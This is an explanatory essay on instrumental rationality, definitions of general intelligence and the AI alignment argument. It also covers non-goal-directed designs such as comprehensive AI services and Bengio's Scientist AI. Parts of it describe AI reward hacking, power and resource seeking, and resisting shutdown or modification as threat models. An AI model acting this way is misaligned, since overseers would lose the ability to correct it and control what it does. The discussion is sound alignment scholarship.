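# Instrumental rationality, general intelligence, and why capable means-end reasoners are hard to align

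## What is instrumental rationality, and what does the argument about AI claim?

Instrumental rationality, or means-end reasoning, is the selection of actions that best serve an end, whatever that end is. Philosophers have long treated it as the part of practical reason that concerns how to get what one wants rather than what to want. Economists and decision theorists gave it a mathematical form in the twentieth century. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, suspect that skill at finding means to ends is what makes an AI system both useful and hard to keep safe.

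The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned*, from 2022 or later, presents one version of that suspicion. It claims that choosing effective means to an end is central to general intelligence, that this makes AI safety a different kind of problem from the safety of aircraft or bridges, and that the problem should grow as AI systems become more capable. These claims use a few terms that an ordinary case can introduce.

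### Ends, means and agents

Suppose a gardener named Rosa wants to eat tomatoes from her own plot this August. She wants this for its own sake, not to save money or impress anybody, so eating the tomatoes is a *final goal* (many writers say "terminal goal"). She also wants young plants, a sunny bed and a full water butt, but only because they lead to tomatoes. These are *instrumental goals*, and they last only as long as they help. If it rained every night until August, Rosa would stop caring about the water butt. Whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on why someone has it, so money is an instrumental goal for most people but a final goal for a miser.

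The larger plan that an instrumental goal serves can also limit how the goal is pursued. The post *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* uses the example of a restaurant kitchen. A cook who cared about one cake for its own sake might take all the clean plates and counter space, but a cook who bakes the cake because the restaurant needs it has a reason to leave some plates for the other cooks.

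Rosa is an *agent* because she chooses what to do based on how she expects it to affect her goal. Her tomato plants bend towards the sun, but they do not weigh alternatives. Whether living things have purposes in some other sense is an old dispute. *On the nature of purpose* (Nora Ammann, 2021) discusses an exchange of letters about it between the philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Daniel Dennett. The argument about AI needs only this narrower notion of agency.

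To *optimise* is to search among options for the one that scores highest on some measure, as Rosa does when she looks through a seed catalogue for the variety with the heaviest yield. Her *capability* is how well she achieves ends across different tasks and environments. She has some capability if she can raise tomatoes in the mild valley where she learned to garden, and much more if she can also raise them on a cold hillside, mend the greenhouse and find buyers for the surplus.

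### Two meanings of instrumental rationality

People use the phrase "instrumental rationality" for two rather different standards, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The philosophers' standard goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that anyone who wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs them, the indispensable means within their power. He called a command to take such means a hypothetical imperative, because it binds only a person who has the end. Many philosophers now treat this standard as a demand for consistency. Suppose Rosa intends to have tomatoes in August and believes that she will have none unless she waters the plants, but does not intend to water them. She is inconsistent, whether or not tomatoes are worth having. She can resolve the inconsistency by deciding to water the plants or by giving up on tomatoes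 this year. It would also disappear if she found out that she was mistaken about the watering. Ralph Wedgwood's 2011 article "Instrumental Rationality", which appears in the essay's list of references, belongs to this literature.

Decision theorists ask for something more exact. An agent should choose the act with the highest *expected utility*, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the formula is

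EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In words: take each outcome the act might have, multiply its probability given that act by its utility, and add up the results.

Say Rosa can grow her tomatoes from seed or buy seedlings. A crop is worth 100 to her and no crop is worth 0. The money and trouble involved count as a loss of 2 for seeds and 15 for seedlings. She has a 70 per cent chance of a crop with seeds and a 90 per cent chance with seedlings.

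- Seeds: 0.7 × (100 − 2) + 0.3 × (0 − 2) = 68.6 − 0.6 = 68
- Seedlings: 0.9 × (100 − 15) + 0.1 × (0 − 15) = 76.5 − 1.5 = 75

She should buy the seedlings. If a crop were worth only 10 to her, the same calculation would give 5 for seeds and −6 for seedlings, and she should sow seeds. If it were worth 2, both values would be negative, and she should grow nothing.

Kant's principle would not have settled Rosa's choice between seeds and seedlings. Either might give her a crop, so neither is indispensable, and she meets the philosophers' standard whichever she picks. The two standards also differ in when an agent may stop. Rosa is fully consistent once she has taken the steps she needs, but an agent that maximises expected utility must take any further step that raises it. If a spare plant raised the chance of a crop from 90 to 91 per cent and had no downside, leaving it out would be a mistake,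 and the same would be true of each further plant that improved the chance.

The usual defence of the stricter rule starts from a few axioms about preferences. *Some thoughts on "rationality"*, a 2021 post on the same blog as the essay, gives the standard reason for obeying them, which is that other people can exploit an agent who does not. One of the axioms forbids preferences that run in a circle. Imagine that Rosa prefers cherry tomatoes to plum, plum to beefsteak, and beefsteak to cherry, and that she will pay ten pence to swap a seedling for one she likes better. She starts with a cherry seedling. A dealer swaps it for a beefsteak, then the beefsteak for a plum, then the plum for a cherry. Rosa has a cherry seedling again but is thirty pence poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An agent whose preferences obey the full set of axioms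 behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

The same post is mostly about why real agents seldom get that far. An agent may be unable to list all the options or their consequences, may have so little data for estimating probabilities that a crude rule of thumb would do better, or may face a well-defined problem that would take too long to compute. An agent with limited time and memory may then succeed more often by using simple heuristics than by trying to optimise, and which heuristics work well depends on the environment. On this view, called bounded rationality, the same person can be fully rational at noughts and crosses but only boundedly rational in a national economy. The author doubts that even a very strong AI would escape these limits in complex social systems.

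Neither standard supplies the agent's ends. A neighbour who wanted Rosa's crop to fail could reason just as consistently as she does, and could use the same formula with the utilities reversed. So we can't tell what an agent is after just from knowing that it is instrumentally rational, though we may still be able to predict something about how it will behave. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" is one of the argument's sources, is humble about what ends a superintelligent machine might have but much less humble about its means. Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that certain means are worth pursuing for a very wide range of ends.

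The essay uses the decision theorists' meaning, or something close to it. It defines instrumental rationality as reasoning that "selects those means which are optimal in view of the end". Requiring optimal means is much stronger than requiring only indispensable ones, and the definition doesn't mention giving up the end.

### Two ways to get an AI's goal wrong

If instrumental rationality cannot supply the ends, the builders of an AI system have to. *Alignment* is the match between what the system pursues and what its designers or users intend. A prior question is which goals people ought to give such systems, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel has called the normative question of alignment. The essay is instead about the technical question of whether designers who know what they want can get the system to pursue it and keep pursuing it.

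Developers of modern AI usually write a rule that scores the system's behaviour, rather than writing a goal into the system. A training process then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. The rule is called a *reward function* if higher scores are better and a *loss function* if lower scores are better. Problems can arise both in the rule and in what the system learns from it.

Suppose engineers want a computer-controlled greenhouse to produce ripe tomatoes. They need a number that a computer can collect, so they reward the controller for the amount of red that a camera sees among the leaves. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for their goal. The controller learns that it can score very well by switching on a red lamp. This is a failure of *goal specification*, because the controller did what the engineers rewarded, which was not what they wanted. Researchers call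 the resulting behaviour specification gaming or *reward hacking*.

Now suppose the engineers choose a better reward, the weight of ripe tomatoes, checked by a person who tastes them. All the tomatoes in the training greenhouse are red varieties. A controller that pursues ripeness and one that pursues redness will behave alike there and earn the same reward, so training can't select for the first. Then Rosa plants a yellow variety. The controller has learned to pursue redness, so it runs the heating and feeding as skilfully as before but lets the ripe yellow fruit rot on the vine. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained with the right reward learns a goal that agrees with that reward only in the situations it met in training. Planting the yellow tomatoes caused a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later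 meets.

One way to tell the two failures apart is by how the bad behaviour would score on the engineers' measure. The red lamp scores well, but the rotting yellow tomatoes would score badly if anyone were still applying the measure. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of the online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, uses another common pair of names. *Outer alignment* means that the reward function agrees with what people want. *Inner alignment* means that the system's learned estimate of a plan's value matches the reward the plan would eventually earn. A system can lack both kinds of alignment.

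More training of the same kind won't necessarily fix the second failure. Another thousand red tomatoes, for example, would teach the greenhouse controller nothing about yellow ones. The essay *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that developers train AI systems on their outward behaviour, which leaves many features of the underlying goal undetermined.

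### The argument, step by step

*Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* appears on a blog without a byline, but its author is very probably Nora Ammann. The same blog has a copy of *On the nature of purpose*, which Ammann posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2021, and in another post on the blog, *The Inner Workings of Resourcefulness* (2021), the author looks back at "Nora-from-early-2020". The essay is also undated, but the newest works in its reference list are from 2022.

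The essay makes its argument in continuous prose. The steps below roughly summarize it, with each step's type in brackets.

1. Instrumental rationality is reasoning that selects the best means to whatever end an agent pursues. (Definition)
2. Intelligence is a capacity to solve problems, and it is more general the better it carries over to different problems and environments. (Definition)
3. AI systems solve problems by searching over possible actions and their outcomes, or over whole patterns of behaviour, and selecting what appears best for their goal. (Empirical)
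4. So means-end reasoning is a core feature of general intelligence. (Inference from 1, 2 and 3; the first claim)
5. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a goal so that it pursues what its designers intended and keeps doing so under distribution shift. (Empirical)
6. When a system optimises a proxy hard enough, the proxy stops tracking the intended goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. (Empirical)
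7. Resources, power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. (Inference from 1, together with an empirical assumption about what is useful in the world)
8. So the danger in AI comes from the same ability that makes it effective, and safety measures have to hold up against a system that plans and adapts. Safety in aerospace or civil engineering is not like this. (Inference from 4 to 7; the second claim)
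9. A more capable system is better at achieving ends, and so at finding means, across more environments. (Definition, with help from 4)
10. So alignment should get harder as AI systems become more capable. (Inference from 4 to 9; the third claim)

Step 3 is harder to classify than its label suggests. The author writes that AI is intelligent "in virtue of" this kind of search, which sounds like part of a definition. If it is, step 4 follows almost at once but covers only systems that search this way. If step 3 instead describes how trained AI systems work, it could be false of some of them. The essay allows that goal-directedness may emerge in training even if designers never planned for it, but we would need evidence to tell whether it did in a particular system. The author's confidence in step 4 also varies. The opening paragraph calls means-end reasoning "plausibly" a core feature of general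 intelligence, but the essay drops the qualifier a little later.

The author bases the danger in step 7 on Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives a six-premise argument for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. It starts from the view that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over people if their objectives were faulty. The essay adds that an agent has reason to gather resources even when it is very unsure what the future holds, because resources help in so many possible futures. An agent also has reason to resist being switched off or modified if it expects to do badly by its goal as a result.

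The essay looks for forms of means-end reasoning that people could align, rather than concluding that developers should build AI without it. A system without means-end reasoning would probably be too weak to be worth having, and competing firms and armies would not adopt it.

Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. A generally intelligent system that did not pursue goals would disprove the first claim, but steps 6 and 7 could still be true of every system that does pursue goals. The first two claims could also be true and the third false, if greater capability made it easier for people to specify goals, or made systems better at understanding what people mean, and these gains kept pace with the new dangers. Moving from step 9 to step 10 requires assuming that the gains will not keep pace, and the essay does not state this assumption.

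## Is choosing means to ends what makes intelligence general?

The idea that intelligence consists in finding means to ends is older than the field of AI alignment. Around 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It used means-end reasoning, and the same routine could prove theorems in logic or solve the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. If intelligence does consist in finding means to ends, this program had the core of general intelligence, even if it had very little else.

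### The General Problem Solver

Its method was *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then searches for an operator (an available action) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator applies to the current situation, the program uses it and compares again. If not, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a situation where the operator would apply, and works on that subgoal in the same way.

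Rosa the gardener wants to get her surplus tomatoes from her plot to a market stall ten miles away. The difference between where they are and where she wants them is distance. Her van can reduce that distance, but its battery is flat, so her subgoal is to charge it. She needs a charger for that, but a neighbour has borrowed it, so her further subgoal is to get it back. She can walk next door straight away, so she fetches the charger, charges the battery and drives to market. To do this, she needed to know which actions reduce which differences and what each action requires.

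Newell and Simon (1976) use school algebra to explain what the method gains in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, a program could try one number after another until the two sides agreed, but Newell and Simon would not call it intelligent. A better program compares the equation with the form it needs, which is X on the left and a number on the right. It subtracts 2X from both sides to remove the 2X on the right, which gives 3X + 3 = 15. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the 3 on the left, which gives 3X = 12. Dividing both sides by 3 gives X = 4, so the program solves the equation in three steps without trying any wrong ones.

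Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence, since better programs search less. Some chess programs of the time built search trees with a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because they knew which moves were worth considering. People had to supply the General Problem Solver with that kind of knowledge by writing down the operators and the differences they reduce for each new subject. So although Newell and Simon measured intelligence by the ability to achieve stated ends, they denied that any single "intelligence principle" lay behind it.

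They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could choose means to one end, winning at chess, as well as the best human player, but it could do nothing else. Being very good at choosing means is therefore not enough for general intelligence. A defender of the first claim has to add that the skill must carry over to many ends and environments.

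### A formula for success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made that addition exact. They started from existing definitions of intelligence, of which they had collected more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They boiled these down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a score:

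Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. The formula treats it simply as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The environment fixes what earns reward, so each environment brings a goal with it.
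- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
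- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Simple environments get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that an agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what it has seen. For example, when an intelligence test asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, only 10 is counted as correct, even though a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

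In an example with just three environments, complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.7 in each.

- Specialist: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5
- Generalist: 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.7 = 0.6125

The generalist scores higher overall, although it is worse at the specialist's only task. Deep Blue scores much lower than this specialist, because chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions worked well after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

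But the ranking depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on another computer the shortest programs for the second and third environments are 4 and 5 bits long. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. With the same two agents, the specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to about 0.42.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. On a suitable machine, this environment has such a short program that it gets most of the weight. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that changing the machine alters complexity by at most a constant, but that constant goes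 into an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no successful way to define which machines are natural.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* adds a different complaint.

 

Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that 2019 paper points out that they hardly affect an agent's score. The score depends almost entirely on simpler environments, so the formula measures performance over a narrower range than the phrase "wide range of environments" suggests.

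One could fix these faults in the measure and keep the informal definition. Two other features bear more directly on the first claim. Legg and Hutter chose to include goals in the definition. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set that case aside because nobody could observe or use such intelligence. They also place no limits on how the agent works internally, so the formula measures only its success at reaching goals.

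Planning often helps. In one of their examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward at once, while climbing earns nothing until the next turn, when the agent slides down and collects a larger reward. Climbing earns more than five times as much over two turns, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead climbs only by accident. An agent can also score well without planning, though, by following a table of memorised moves, which involves no comparing of options or setting of subgoals. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could memorise the first moves of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. If the table is long enough, the agent scores close to AIXI because rewards in the distant future count for very little.

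### Subtasks that many goals share

The formula also doesn't explain how one agent could succeed in so many environments. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tailcalled (2022) offers an explanation that starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task. For example, a program that does arithmetic correctly beats one that does not on a page of sums where each right answer earns a point. But the set of all possible tasks also includes one where each right answer loses a point, so the program's advantage cancels out over the whole set.

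People face the first kind of task all the time and the second almost never. More generally, tailcalled argues that real problems break down into recurring subtasks, so a method for one of them can be reused. Arithmetic helps Rosa with her seed order, her market stall and her greenhouse repairs. If every goal needed its own algorithm, nothing would count as general intelligence. Writers on AI risk mostly use the term "instrumental convergence" for shared goals such as gaining resources, but tailcalled also applies it to shared methods. For instance, one kind of image-processing network is widely useful because of the way light interacts with the world.

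In a comment on the post, Logan Zoellner objected that simplicity, not instrumental convergence, is the root of intelligence. Factoring large numbers and winning at Go share no subgoals, and neither involves gathering resources, but an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses will do better at both than one that tries programs blindly. tailcalled replied that people use quite different algorithms for the two tasks, as the theory predicts, and that the tasks do share a need for computing power, which both kinds of program use. Go itself has plenty of common subtasks, such as recognising a "ladder", a pattern of forced moves that turns up in many games.

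The two sides may disagree less than they think, because simplicity and shared subtasks are both kinds of order that a system can exploit. Newell and Simon had already noted that if solutions to a problem were scattered at random, no system could search for them more intelligently than another, and any difference in success would be luck.

The post supports the first claim less than its title suggests, because a skill can be useful for many ends without involving any choice of means. A network that recognises faces is useful to a photographer, a border guard and a burglar, but it does not plan. tailcalled does expect general intelligences to search for means, reasoning that search is itself a fairly general way of solving common subtasks. But tailcalled also allows that the core of intelligence may be many separate tricks, learned from experience or evolution. If so, means-end reasoning is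 one of the most useful tricks, and it relies on the others for its material.

### Other accounts of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in their own knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it already knows. Suppose Rosa learns to grow tomatoes on a cold hillside in one season and her cousin takes twenty. They may now grow equally good crops, but Rosa needed less experience to learn how.

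Legg and Hutter's formula can handle part of this, because it counts reward from the first turn, so early failures lower a slow learner's score. But it doesn't adjust for built-in knowledge. The table of memorised moves is the extreme case, since all its knowledge is built in and it learns nothing. Chollet's account naturally explains why such a table seems unintelligent.

A defender of the first claim might answer that learning is means-end reasoning too, since a learner searches for the hypothesis that fits best. This stretches the idea a long way, because when Rosa notices that her plants wilt after an east wind, she learns something without choosing a means to anything. And if every search counts as means-end reasoning, then the training process that adjusts an AI system is a means-end reasoner, whether or not the system it produces is one.

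In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from decades of test results. They give ten abilities equal weight: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Planning is a small part of on-the-spot reasoning, so a system could plan very well and still fall far short of general intelligence because, for example, it could not store long-term memories.

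Such a list describes human abilities without explaining why they belong together. tailcalled's theory could explain why, since memory and reading help with nearly everything people want to do. But a dictionary is also useful for many ends, and being useful in this way doesn't make memory or reading a form of reasoning about means.

In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis in philosophy, Guan disputes the first claim, arguing that good performance often happens without intelligence. Guan's examples are a student who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a taught procedure, a homeowner who makes a fortune because prices in the neighbourhood happen to rise, and a chatbot that gives satisfying answers without understanding language.

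The first two examples count against judging intelligence by a single success, but Legg and Hutter judge it by performance across many environments. The student would get stuck on a different problem, and the homeowner would lose money in a falling market. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, in which a man offers a player ten-dollar notes one at a time and the player gets each note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say "yes", but this time the man shoots anybody who does. A dim player who says "no" survives by "dumb luck", which would not last over many environments. The chatbot example is weaker because it assumes that chatbots understand nothing, which is part of what is in dispute.

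Guan has a better point about the standard of rationality. If an agent must perform as well as any possible agent to count as rational, then a computer with a slower processor fails, and no real machine passes. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* also requires optimal means, so if intelligence were just instrumental rationality, nothing on Earth would be intelligent. A lower threshold avoids this problem, but then somebody has to choose the threshold and the environments that count, and different choices give different notions of rationality.

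Guan also rejects the more modest view that researchers can build instrumentally rational machines and expect intelligence to emerge as a by-product. Guan proposes instead that intelligence comes from an ability to adapt and a network of motivations that can generate new motivations. This makes changing one's ends part of being intelligent. Others share this view.

### Can intelligence examine its own ends?

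Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a standard case for catastrophic risk from AI depends on two different senses of "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

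In the first premise, a superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the second, intelligence is roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, as Bostrom explains. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense but deny that the two together yield the conclusion. They also think that using one sense throughout would not repair the argument. A mind with general intelligence could ask whether paperclips are worth making, as humans ask about their own goals, and might change its mind. A system with only instrumental intelligence might resemble AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but has no conception of anything beyond the board. It is hard to see how such a system could threaten anybody.

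Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would need some standard to judge them by. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would still have its old goal, so it would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be to keep that goal. In an exception Häggström describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser switches goals, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches, but it does so for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that even reflection on goals is instrumental, and that it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

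This reply works for an agent that has one fixed final goal and judges everything by it, but the question is whether a generally intelligent agent must be like that. Häggström recounts that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser could not simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal had always been something like "paperclips until I find a worthier goal". If goals can be redescribed this freely, any change of mind can count as instrumental. The first claim then becomes true, but it can no longer be used to predict how an intelligent system will behave. Häggström also concedes that humans may not have final goals, and a trained AI system could lack them too.

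Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* offers a stronger defence of orthogonality by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no inclination to act on them. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung responds by citing reinforcement learning, in which developers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems, for example, circle endlessly because doing so earns points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also train a system to handle a wide range of complex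 real-world tasks under almost any reward.

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it only concerns what is possible. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people infer from it that unfriendly AI is fairly likely, or even that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other. Those claims need evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals the systems end up with.

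### Identity, necessary part or usual companion

The first claim is false if it means that general intelligence and means-end reasoning are the same thing. Deep Blue did a great deal of means-end reasoning but had no general intelligence. To be generally intelligent, a system also needs knowledge, memory and the ability to learn. And questioning an ambition seems to be as much a use of intelligence as pursuing it.

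The claim that means-end reasoning is a necessary part of general intelligence is much easier to defend. The obvious objection is that the table of memorised moves succeeds without reasoning, but such a table would be impractically large. If an environment can respond in ten different ways on each turn, a table covering every possible course of the first fifty turns needs about 10^50 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A real system therefore has to work out most of its answers as problems arise. When a problem is unfamiliar and takes several steps, the system has to find which steps lead to the result. This is means-end reasoning, whether the system uses explicit search or some less tidy method. Accounts that compete with the first claim can be consistent with this one. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning in their list, and Müller and Cannon find it plausible that general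 intelligence includes instrumental intelligence.

So the claim that choosing means to ends is a necessary part of general intelligence still stands for systems with limited memory and computing power that have to deal with new problems. But an agent can have this ability without having a final goal to use it for. A route planner finds the quickest way to any address a driver types in, and has no destination of its own. Final goals may usually accompany general intelligence without being part of it, and the later steps of the argument about AI depend on how often they do.

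## Could an AI be generally useful without pursuing goals?

A route planner has no goals of its own, but it is useful only for finding routes. Several researchers think developers could build an AI that also has no goals of its own but is useful for almost everything. If they are right, a generally intelligent system doesn't need a final goal, and developers could avoid the dangers that come from an AI's own goals.

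In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates the chance that a photograph shows a ripe tomato is not goal-directed, as long as its training treats false positives and false negatives alike. If its developers made one kind of error count double, the program would lean towards one answer, which Bengio and colleagues would call a preference.

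### Services that finish and stop

The engineer Eric Drexler objects that people who write about superintelligence usually imagine a mind with goals, whereas AI research mostly produces systems that perform tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed an alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, according to Lee's summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021).

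Drexler's slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explain how such services could together provide general intelligence. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it, including the development of new AI. People who need a service that doesn't exist yet can then have AI develop one. Eventually, the collection can do anything a general agent could do, without any single service being able to do it all.

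Suppose Rosa the gardener wants a tomato that resists blight. One service reads the literature on resistant varieties, another proposes crosses, and a third predicts their yields. Each returns its answer and stops. But somebody has to decide which services to call and in what order, and that is means-end reasoning. Rosa can do it herself, or she can use another service that plans the project and then stops too. Drexler also allows for agents, as one kind of product among many that people can build when they want one. So his proposal keeps means-end reasoning but does without a single system that pursues its own goal across all its work.

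Some bounded services of this kind already exist, such as programs that predict protein shapes very well. But the leading products of 2026 are single models that do many jobs, which looks less like Drexler's collection of specialists. His later essay *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A large model can fit that description if each job gets its own session with a clear end.

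### Systems that only predict

A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "The ripe tomato was" continues with "red" 80 per cent of the time and with "yellow" 20 per cent of the time. A model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of about 0.50, while one that gives "red" 99 per cent and "yellow" 1 per cent has an average penalty of about 0.93.

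- Accurate model: 0.8 × −ln(0.8) + 0.2 × −ln(0.2) ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50
- Overconfident model: 0.8 × −ln(0.99) + 0.2 × −ln(0.01) ≈ 0.01 + 0.92 = 0.93

A model gets the lowest penalty by predicting the true proportions, so this kind of training doesn't reward leaning towards either word. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues don't count a language model at this stage as goal-directed.

A predictor trained on human text can still produce goal-directed behavior, because the people who wrote the text have goals. If a document opens like a fraudster's email, the best prediction of the rest is more fraud. A programmer can also make the predictor the core of an agent by writing a goal into the text, asking for the next step, carrying it out, adding the result to the text and repeating. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that a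 model trained to imitate human writing may also come to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

Plenty of these predictors exist, because developers make chatbots by training them further. Without that further training they are called base models, and they are weak at unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the latest base models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Scores rose when developers built models that reason at length before they answer, which could mean that base models lack time to think rather than goals. But developers usually also train reasoning models to reach correct results, so the comparison doesn't settle which change raised the scores.

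### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would not imitate people. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but would not act. In the 2025 design, one component generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it had goals, intelligence and a range of available actions. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and it could only return probabilities.

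The 2026 design changes the training data to record who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. An ordinary language model learns from the sentence itself, whereas the training data for Scientist AI would record that the company made the statement on a certain date. The system, called the Predictor, would separately estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. A user could ask what the company would say about the product or whether the product is safe, and might get quite different answers.

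For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much harm releasing an answer might do, and the system withholds the answer if the added risk is above a threshold.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. If a forecaster announces that garden centres will run out of tomato seedlings, gardeners may rush to buy them and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones, and it would then be steering events. Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant* training. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and they never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after it answered. It can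 still predict the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't favour one effect over another.

A dangerous Predictor might still turn up by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on that chance:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random ones that score about equally well in training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because training never rewards the harm. These are reasons to expect low values, not measurements of them. The bound also doesn't cover misuse by people or the safety of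 any agent built around the Predictor.

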